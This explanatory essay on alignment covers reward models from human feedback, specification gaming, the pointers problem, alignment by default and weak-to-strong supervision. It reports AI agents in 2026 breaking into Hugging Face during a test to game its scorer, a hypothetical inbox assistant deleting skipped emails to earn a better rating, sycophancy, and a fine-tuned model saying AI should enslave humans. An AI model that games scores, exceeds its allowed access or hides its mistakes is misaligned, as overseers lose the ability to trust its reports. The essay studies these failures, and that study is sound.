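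They suggest building such a model from a very capable language model, whose internal activations would represent the features that are really present. To get a second set of activations that represents the rater's beliefs, developers could tell the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They would fit the values Rᵢ to the rater's scores using the second set, then apply those values to the first.

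Lang and Forré call the imitation of the rater's beliefs the most speculative part of their proposal, and they report no experiments. A model told to think like a person might change its answers without changing its internal state in the right way. The model would also have to detect the security holes that people miss, because otherwise it would have nothing to correct. The main theory assumes numerical scores, and some of its guarantees can fail if raters only make comparisons.

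### Does feedback teach a judgement or select one?

The backflip experiment and InstructGPT used feedback in different ways. The simulated robot's reward model had not been pretrained on descriptions or videos of backflips, so it had to learn from the comparisons which movements to reward. InstructGPT was built from GPT-3, which had already been trained on a huge amount of text, including many good answers to questions. Feedback may mainly have trained it to produce the kind of text people wanted, out of the many kinds it could already produce.

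Selecting a judgement that a model already represents can take few labels. Suppose a model represents a thousand possible standards for a good poem, and one of them matches the reader's taste. If each comparison rules out half of the remaining standards, ten comparisons are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A million standards would take twenty. Real comparisons are noisier and less well chosen, so more are needed, but the number still grows slowly as the number of standards increases. A model that doesn't represent the right standard has to learn it, which usually takes many more examples.

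The best-known evidence for selection is *LIMA* (2023), in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. People judged its responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues suggested that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people, an idea known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

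But people's approval is an unreliable measure of what a model has learned. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT. Raters thought the imitations were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had copied its style and gained little of its factual accuracy. A small amount of fine-tuning can therefore seem to teach a model more than it does.

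*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), by Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues, tested models on maths and reasoning. A handful of examples was enough to teach the style of an answer, but accuracy kept rising as the researchers added more. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising with thousands more correct labels. Large sets of examples therefore seem to teach models more than style, at least for skills of this kind.

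For broad standards such as helpfulness, there is stronger evidence that human comparisons select something the model has already learned rather than teach it something new. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although nearly all of its fine-tuning data was in English. That would be surprising if the contractors had taught it what following an instruction means. Wen and colleagues trained an assistant without human labels, and it did about as well on average as its human-supervised counterpart, so the base model probably already represented much of what it would have learned from human comparisons.

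Even when feedback only selects, it can supply information that the model can't get any other way, such as one reader's private fondness for poems about the sun. The gravitational-wave physicists could also provide such information by comparing pairs of papers and saying which they would rather read, without explaining why. If a model already distinguishes fringe physics from mainstream physics, a few dozen comparisons might be enough to make it use that distinction. It would probably need many more to learn when a strange paper deserves serious consideration, because the physicists disagree about some of these cases and change their minds as the field develops.

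## Specifying a goal that a system already understands

A model that can tell urgent emails from routine ones still needs an objective that makes it act on the difference. The *specification problem* is that the objective someone writes down can differ from what they want. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system scores well on the written objective but defeats the objective's purpose.

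In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used these points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and didn't finish the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

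That program had learned only from the game, so it could not have learned that the researchers wanted it to race. Current models have usually learned what people want from them. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI initially said they did it to steal the test's solutions. Outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

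Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for another way to pass. They expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended method, and tried to make it look as if they had. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. About 700 agents joined the attack, and their reasoning shows that they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. A clearer description of the tasks might therefore have changed little. The evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts.

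### The pointers problem

Sometimes people can't state a system's objective in terms of what they care about, even if they choose their words carefully. John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, calls this the *pointers problem*. People value things in their own model of the world, and many of these are latent variables, such as a friend's happiness. We infer happiness from what the friend says and does, and may never learn whether we were right.

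Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the contractor removes the plaque just before the launch, we don't get what we wanted, but we may never find out.

Let z be the state of the things a person cares about, U(z) its value to them, and o what they observe. The person can't report U(z), only an estimate of it:

R = Σ P(z | o) U(z)

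where P(z | o) is how likely they think each state is, given what they have observed. A system can raise R by improving z, but also by changing o.

Suppose that, to the owner of an inbox, each email her assistant handles is worth 1 and each important email it misses is worth −10. She rates its work at the end of each week.

| What the assistant does | Emails dealt with | Important emails missed | Missed emails she finds | Her rating | Actual value |
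|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works fast and keeps every email | 50 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Works carefully | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Works fast and deletes what it skipped | 50 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 30 |

She values careful work most, but she gives the highest rating to the assistant that deletes the evidence. If an assistant happens to delete a few skipped emails early in training, the better rating makes it more likely to do so again, even if it has no plan to deceive her.

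Wentworth also asks which variables in the system's model, if any, correspond to the things a person values. Someone may want the ghost of a relative to be at peace, but an accurate model of the world may contain no ghosts. Even when the thing they value is real, the system may categorize the world differently than people do. For example, doctors use "depression" for a cluster of symptoms, but a system might predict each symptom well without grouping them that way.

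One reader objected that an advanced system will understand English, so people can identify the right variables by describing them, and that making the system care about those variables is a separate problem. Wentworth replied that understanding what he means isn't enough. Suppose training rewards a system whenever he presses a button, and he promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The system may understand exactly what he wants and still give him a design with harmful side effects, as long as he is unlikely to notice them before he presses the button.

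A system might not need a full description of human values if its goal is to cooperate with whatever people's goals turn out to be. Abram Demski notes in *The Pointers Problem* that such a goal could be much simpler than the human goals it refers to. But a system with this goal might manipulate people into having goals that are easy to satisfy, or tamper with the signal that measures its performance.

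### Does understanding values make alignment easier?

Language models can already give sensible answers to many questions about what people value. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett claimed that this should make researchers more optimistic about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He addressed his argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have long considered alignment extremely difficult.

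MIRI's researchers often explained the specification problem with stories about wishes that go wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

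Barnett takes such stories to imply that it would be hard to write down a function that ranks outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to such a function, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether it is good. He writes that "the system is able to transparently pinpoint to us which outcomes are good".

Barnett argues that a system's knowledge of human values is of little use if the system might lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 states its judgements openly, so developers can use them as a reward when they train another system. Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected very advanced systems to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

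Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He considers "getting a shape into the AI's preferences" a different and much harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared good predictions to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but wouldn't solve the main problem. Soares had made the same point elsewhere, writing that "the hard bit is in making it care". He has guessed that at least 80% of the problem is aiming a system at any chosen target, and the rest is choosing the right one.

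Bensinger explained that preferences might be harder to instil than knowledge because "reality 'bites back' when an AI has false beliefs", but not when it has the wrong preferences. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will make wrong predictions, probably in other subjects too, so training tends to correct the fault. But a system can be excellent at chemistry and still be indifferent to human welfare.

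Another commenter objected that developers decide what training penalises. If half of the training examples reward good behaviour, training should penalise bad preferences as much as false beliefs. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to do so, perhaps because its developers want diamonds. It will make as many diamonds in training as an AI that really wants them, so training would not favour either.

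This is the planner-reward problem applied to a machine instead of a person. Bensinger's example shows that good behaviour in training doesn't determine a system's goal, but not how often training produces something like the AI that wants digits of pi, which depends on the training method's inductive biases. The example also leaves open what current models are like, and one commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them.

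### How good the function has to be

Barnett and the MIRI researchers also disagree about how good a value function must be. Barnett thinks it only needs to match the judgement of an average person, and that MIRI's older essays implied the same standard. Soares thinks the result would be terrible if a very powerful system pushed the world as far as possible towards whatever GPT-4 calls moral. Barnett concedes that extreme optimisation could expose strange errors in a function that is only as good as human judgement, and that people would still need better ways of supervising advanced systems.

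The pointers problem is another reason for doubt. Barnett quotes an older web page, which he assumes Yudkowsky wrote, that says we need a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. GPT-4 judges descriptions in words, which somebody has to supply. If the inbox assistant reports that it dealt with fifty emails and nothing is outstanding, GPT-4 will approve of its work, just as the owner did. GPT-4 could judge the work better than she did if it had access to the deleted emails, but then the assistant would have a reason to hide its mistakes from GPT-4 too.

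One reply to Barnett pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation. A language model could be part of the decision-making system, with access to all of its information. This would be an advantage, though something would still have to make the system follow the model's advice.

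A year later, Barnett restated his argument without most of the history. He wrote that many people around 2015 had expected AI systems to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but that language models usually do what their users mean.

He is right about ordinary requests. A current assistant that controlled a broom would almost certainly stop when the cauldron was full. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face failed in a different way from the broom, which misunderstood its instructions. They understood what the test was for and tried to get a passing score without doing what it required.

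Vojta Kovarik's position in the same discussion is consistent with both observations. He thinks current models do care about people's preferences, but that the hard part is getting much more powerful systems to do so robustly. Such a system would have to have no goals that conflict with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep to them when it pursues its goals much harder.

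### Alignment by default

In 2020, three years before Barnett's post, Wentworth had described a way in which understanding human values could lead a system to adopt them. His argument has three steps:

1. A learner that trains on a huge amount of unlabelled data develops concepts that help it predict the data. If human values are a natural abstraction, it will probably have a concept of them.
2. Developers then train the same system on a modest amount of feedback about what people want.
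3. The feedback contains mistakes, but the system doesn't have to construct the concept of human values from it. It only has to select the existing concept that fits the feedback best.

Wentworth called this *alignment by default*, because developers could achieve it without inventing any special technique. He put the chance of it at about 10%.

The figure is low partly because the feedback might select a concept other than human values, such as "what the raters approve of". This proxy fits the feedback better because it also predicts the raters' mistakes.

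We can estimate when the proxy wins by treating learning as a search for the shortest explanation of the feedback. Suppose raters misjudge 2% of cases in a predictable way, for instance by approving harms that they can't see. If the system explains the ratings by what is good for people, it has to treat those mistakes as random noise. Each rating then takes an average of

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

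to specify. If it explains them by what raters approve of, it predicts every rating and needs no extra bits. But this concept may be more complicated to pick out, because it includes the raters' blind spots. If that costs an extra 50 bits, human values give the shorter explanation for roughly the first 350 ratings, and the proxy does after that. Beyond that point, more feedback of the same quality does harm.

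The numbers are invented, and neural networks don't literally search for the shortest explanation. The example still shows why Wentworth's argument needs the feedback to be modest and depends heavily on how much simpler human values are than the proxy, given the concepts the system already has.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that the proxy may be no more complicated than the intended goal. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot in which one component predicts the user's reply and another, the critic, learns from human ratings to score possible answers. The critic has access to the first component's internal state. Favouring honesty requires the critic to compare an answer with the chatbot's representation of what is true, while favouring answers that please the user requires it to use the chatbot's representation of what the user believes.

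Both comparisons are useful for predicting replies, so the chatbot probably already makes them, and they are about equally complex. They give different scores when the user is wrong. The user may then give a low rating to an honest answer and a high rating to a false one they believe. The critic therefore predicts ratings better if it favours replies that match what users already think. By the earlier calculation, the proxy takes close to zero extra bits to specify, so a few predictable mistakes are enough to select it.

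Unlike this chatbot, whose critic starts from scratch, real language models begin by learning from human text. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that this probably does a lot to make current models mostly nice, but warns that the effect might weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning.

A system might also be safe without having quite the right concept. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares such systems to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many practical uses even though small changes to a picture can fool them in ways that wouldn't fool a person. A system with strange motives might likewise behave acceptably in new situations. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this when the system is smarter than people and has a chance to take power over them.

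### Evidence from trained models

An assistant whose goal is to help its users will behave like one whose goal is to win their approval, as long as the users can check the results. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the goals conflict. A model that avoided harms its raters had consistently missed would be evidence for alignment by default. The view of Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would gain support if a model could explain why an action was harmful but took it anyway when that earned more reward.

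Participants in the debate also proposed tests. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could build models that resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, without separate filters on inputs and outputs. Developers still add such filters to their most capable models.

Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that its answer would identify how hard it is to specify the right goal directly and propose an indirect method, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. A model that passed this test would have identified the difficulty without being trained on discussions of it, but it still might not follow its own advice.

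Experiments have clearly shown that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The agents had been rewarded for getting the coin, but in training that had always meant reaching the end of the level. These agents had no concepts learned from human text, so the result is weaker evidence about language models.

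The clearest sign that a little training can select a broad concept in a language model comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something broader than how to write insecure code, and what it learned depended on the intention the examples implied.

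This supports Wentworth's third step, since the examples contained nothing about enslaving people and the model must have drawn on what it had already learned. It also shows that developers can select a concept by accident. If training on insecure code can make a model hostile in general, rewarding a model for passing badly designed tests could train it to pursue passing tests in general.

The Hugging Face attack may be an example. The agents recognised a limit and crossed it, much as MIRI's researchers would predict, but we can't tell from their behaviour alone how they came to put the score first. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during the agents' training. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants the companies to investigate what motives led to the most serious ones and what training produced those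 motives.

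## How much human input steering takes

Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed GPT-4o's behaviour far beyond programming. People can deliberately select a concept with much less data if the model already has that concept and they choose their examples well.

Suppose a shop owner wants a model to flag complaints among her customers' emails, and the model has 1,024 concepts that she might mean. If each yes-or-no label she gives rules out half of the remaining concepts, ten labels are enough to identify the right one. In general, identifying one of n equally likely concepts this way takes log₂ n labels.

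This arithmetic assumes she never makes a mistake. If she answers wrongly at random 10% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Replacing each question with five equivalent ones and taking the majority answer raises the chance of reaching the right concept to 92%, but takes 50 answers. By information theory, each answer carries at most 1 − H₂(0.1) = 0.53 bits, where H₂ is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, so even an ideal method needs about 19 answers. If she is wrong 30% of the time, it needs about 84.

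More answers can therefore make up for random mistakes, but not consistent ones. If the owner always misses sarcastic complaints, further answers make the system more likely to learn the concept "complaints she notices" rather than "complaints".

Two concepts can also agree on nearly all the cases that people label. "Complaint" and "angry email" might differ on 2% of emails. Among 100 emails picked at random, there is a 13% chance that none separates the two, and it takes about 230 to bring that chance below 1%. One deliberately chosen polite complaint would be enough. But if the owner's archive contains no polite complaints and no angry emails that aren't complaints, even labelling every email in it won't separate the two concepts. The agents that learned to run to the end of a level instead of getting the coin had the same problem.

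The concept the owner wants may also be missing from the list. Suppose she wants complaints about kettles that one employee, Dana, repaired. Ten answers will still leave one concept, perhaps "complaints about kettles", and the procedure will not show that it is wrong. The owner can find out only by testing the concept on emails she did not use to select it. To fix it, she has to give the model the repair records.

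### Descriptions and examples

The quickest way to select a concept is to name it. The word "complaints" can replace all ten answers if the model applies it to the same cases the owner would.

Larger models need less human input. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested base models of many sizes on seven language tasks. Most sizes did poorly when given only an instruction, or an instruction and five labelled examples. Accuracy rose steeply with size, and for the largest models, five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

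Even when a person describes the concept they want, a method can pick out a more salient one instead. Canavan and colleagues asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit. For every label-free method except bootstrapping, and for probes trained on easier labelled data, the answers matched toxicity about as well as explicitness or better. The tests used a base model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might follow the question more closely. A few labelled comments that are explicit but not toxic would separate the two concepts directly.

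### Written principles and rubrics

In December 2022 Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, which trains a model using a short list of written principles. First, the model answers a request, criticises its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model to make the rewritten answers more likely. Next, a model compares pairs of responses according to a principle, and developers use its choices to train a reward model. Training on a model's choices this way is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*.

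A few pages of text can guide many thousands of comparisons, and people can revise the text without collecting new labels. But the original version of the method replaced only the human verdicts on harmlessness. People still compared responses for helpfulness, and Burns and colleagues note that the method started with a phase of ordinary RLHF. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants.

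General principles leave a lot to the model's interpretation. *Rubrics* are more specific: they list what a good response to one particular request should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a list into a reward. A model judges each item separately, giving cⱼ = 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of item j. Suppose a reply to a complaint should apologise (weight 1), give the date of the refund (weight 3) and stay under 100 words (weight 1). A long reply with an apology and a date scores 4/5 = 0.8. One that is short and apologetic but leaves out the date scores 0.4.

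Gunjal and colleagues compared scoring separate items with asking a model for one overall rating. Their best version improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and by 7% on a set of hard science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% improvement on a score of 0.30 gives 0.39. Separate items also helped judges, especially smaller ones, agree with the preferred verdicts. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies the method to feedback on students' essays, where no single yes-or-no rule can decide whether it is good.

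Rubrics take work to write. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment on 402 requests, each with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria, about 3,000 in total. A small model trained on four-fifths of the requests, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then declined. On the 81 requests held back for testing, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at its peak, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. The same judge scored both sets, so if the model had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, both scores would have risen.

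A model can write the criteria too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each request and another to choose between two responses using it. Both earn a reward when the choice matches a recorded preference. People don't have to write criteria, but the rubric writer still learns from the preferences, so any blind spots in them can carry over to the rubrics.

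### Directions inside the model

People can also select a concept through a model's activations. With labels, a simple method is to average the activations for true statements and subtract the average for false ones. The result v is a direction, and a program can change the model's activations h while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. This is *activation steering*. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues found directions for truth from a few hundred labelled examples. Pushing a small model along them raised its rate of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger pushes made its answers less helpful.

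Other directions can be found without labelled data. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2023 that subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" gives a direction that makes a model's text more loving. A person still specifies the concept by choosing the two words. Someone also has to check whether a direction found by CCS represents truth.

*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared many steering methods on two models and found that prompting worked better than all the methods that act on a model's activations. Directions in activation space were more useful for detecting concepts. A direction that detects a concept may fail to steer the model, because the model may not use that direction when generating text.

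Canavan and colleagues found that labels on a very simple task can produce a useful detector for a much harder one. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious sequences of computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, but with an 8-billion-parameter model it did so only 67% of the time. No label-free method did so more than 75% of the time when at least 99% of its training commands were safe, as they would be in most real systems.

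Canavan and colleagues also tried a method similar to the shop owner's list. They took 128 or 256 directions found without labels and weighted each by how well it sorted the easy statements. A direction that ranked 90% of the easy pairs correctly got about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of one that did no better than chance. Combining unlabelled data and easy labels in this way sometimes worked better than using either alone, but not reliably.

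### From easy cases to hard ones

People often can't label the cases they care about most. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that even people who have a physics PhD, or are studying for one, can get up to 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* means labelling cases that people can judge and hoping the model applies the same rule to harder ones.

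Hase and colleagues measure this by the share of the benefit of hard labels that easy labels provide:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

To compare easy and hard labels, models are tested on hard questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or none. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 68% with easy ones and 70% with hard ones, easy labels provide 18 of the 20 points gained from hard labels, or 90% of the benefit. On school science, university subjects, trivia and maths problems, this share was usually 70–100%. The "training" was often just a prompt with eight or ten examples, and adding more helped less and less. In one case, a model given maths problems with two or three steps solved one with eight.

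Easy examples may bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. Labels for easy examples could even be better than labels for hard ones if people can collect more of them or make fewer mistakes.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are much less optimistic. They defined difficulty by the results of thousands of language models. If θ is a model's ability and β a question's difficulty, the model answers correctly with probability

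1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

and fitting this formula to all the results gives every question a difficulty. They split each of six benchmarks into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the rest. Improvements were mostly confined to neighbouring levels. With larger gaps, training sometimes left a model worse than it had been before.

The two studies define "easy" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to difficulty for models. The number of steps in a solution correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another. An easy set chosen by people may therefore contain questions that are hard for models, which would make generalisation look better. Hase and colleagues' results are still relevant, because human difficulty is the right measure for deciding what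 people can label.

Kordi and colleagues also started from models that already followed instructions, and trained them on little data. One-tenth of their school maths set is about 130 questions. Training may have had little left to elicit from these models, and five passes over so few questions could easily have made them somewhat worse.

Both studies used questions with definite answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that training on easily supervised tasks will carry over to research problems that are hard to judge. It attributes models' good writing to feedback on similar writing tasks rather than to transfer from maths and code. If so, the success doesn't extend to tasks on which people's feedback is unreliable. As an alternative, the paper considers breaking a hard task into parts that people can check.

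### Weak teachers and strong students

Another way to study the problem is to let a weak model play the part of the human. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new cases, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

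If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its teacher gets 0.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with the weakest teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A reward for confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
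| Predicting people's preferences for ChatGPT | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Extra self-supervised training on the task's text |

The confidence reward trains the student to keep its own answer when it is confident that the teacher is wrong. Without this reward, students copied many of their teachers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to reproduce.

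The low score on preferences is worrying because developers use reward models to steer assistants. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models much more capable than the people supervising them. Their test may also be too easy. A language model has learned a great deal about how people think, so it might copy human mistakes more readily than a small model's mistakes. Its training text also contained people's correct answers to these tasks, but it would not contain them for tasks beyond human ability.

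PGR can also make a weak teacher look more useful than it is. Suppose a strong model scores 75% with no training, 76% after learning from a teacher that scores 60%, and 80% after training on correct labels. PGR is (76 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 80%, but the teacher added only one of the five points that correct labels would have added. Hase and colleagues therefore use the untrained model's score as their baseline.

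Two papers from 2025 show that the method can be fragile. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested image classifiers on photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, and the student did worse than its weak teacher in 11 of 19 cases. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* found larger improvements when teacher and student were closer in size, which is less encouraging for anyone hoping to supervise much more capable systems.

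The highest PGR so far comes from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences. The two people reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods combines weak labels with CCS and reaches a PGR of 0.93. The weak teacher's majority verdict determines which end of the CCS direction means "better". The student then trains mostly on examples where the weak labels and CCS agree.

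The agents reached 0.97 using both weak labels and scores calculated from the correct labels. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and use the results to guide their search. They also found several unintended ways to raise the score, none of which the researchers had predicted.

Tests on new problems gave mixed results. The best method also worked on maths and code. Another worked on maths but failed on code, where the strong model's first guesses were worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, it added half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they asked the model for its preferences too crudely.

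### Human labels and model-made labels

Model judgements can replace human ones with little loss in at least some tasks. In *RLAIF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues trained two systems to summarise text, one using human comparisons of summaries and the other using a model's. People preferred each to a system without such training about 70% of the time, and liked the two equally.

Wen and colleagues, who developed ICM, also trained models on labels from GPT-4o. On Alpaca's helpfulness comparisons, these labels worked about as well as single human labels (65.2% against 65.5%). On tasks with correct answers, GPT-4o's labels were worse than the reference answers by 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA and by about 3 on school maths and identifying authors' gender. The assistant trained on ICM's labels learned up to 2.5 times as fast on chat as the one trained on human labels, but ended up behind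 it on maths and code. Human labels seem to add most where careful people can establish the answer and developers can afford thousands of labels.

Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may do no better than people on Alpaca because its training relied on human preferences. Passing those preferences on to another model would save money without correcting the mistakes in them.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of cases independently, their majority is wrong on about 10%. If half of each judge's mistakes instead come from a blind spot they all share, the majority is wrong on about 13%, and even a majority of a thousand judges would be wrong on at least 10%. Real models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, two models that were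 both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Models can pass traits to other models through labels that show no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, though this generally happened only when both models came from the same base model. Checking labels one by one would not reveal this, so developers also have to test the finished model.

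### Where to spend people's time

A clean label on an easy case can carry as much information as many uncertain ones. By the earlier formula, a yes-or-no label with a 5% chance of error carries up to 0.71 bits, while one with a 40% chance carries up to 0.03, so it takes about 25 of the uncertain labels to match one clean label, even if all the errors are random.

On easy cases, the concept people want a system to learn often gives the same answers as other concepts it could learn instead. For simple sums, the true answer is also the one most people believe. Distinguishing truth from popular belief requires cases where the popular answer is wrong and someone has taken the time to establish the right one. A sensible budget would therefore buy cheap labels for most cases and pay experts to work on a few where the remaining candidate concepts give different answers.

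Experts can contribute even when none of them knows the full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes training on what each expert can rule out. A kidney specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't kidney disease. If there are ten equally likely diagnoses, ruling out one gives log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits for the full diagnosis. About 22 such answers would supply as much information as one full diagnosis, but they may be the only reliable answers available.

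Some trusted labels should stay out of training so that people can use them to notice when the system fails. If the system is wrong on 5% of cases, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it is wrong on one case in 1,000, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. The checked cases must also resemble the ones that matter, since good results on easy questions are weak evidence that a detector will catch harms that people overlook.

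Trusted labels can also improve training. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping at the best point raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but finding that point required correct labels. Choosing the stopping point with the weak teacher's labels raised PGR by only about 5 points.

### Whose answers count

The shop owner can decide what counts as a complaint in her own inbox. A model that serves many people has to combine their answers, and there may be no consistent way to do it. Suppose raters compare three replies to a complaint, one offering a refund, one a repair and one a voucher.

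| Share of raters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | Refund | Repair | Voucher |
| One-third | Repair | Voucher | Refund |
| One-third | Voucher | Refund | Repair |

A reward model gives each reply a single score, so it cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle. For example, two-thirds of raters might prefer a reply offering a refund to one offering a repair, two-thirds might prefer the repair to a voucher, and two-thirds might prefer the voucher to the refund. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, although every rater has a clear favourite. More comparisons from the same raters would not change this.

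Developers could ask each user, give some groups more weight, or let people agree on principles first. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried the third approach by having roughly 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The constitution this produced shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. The organisers decided whom to ask and left out principles that divided the participants, so the vote gave the model no guidance on those disagreements.
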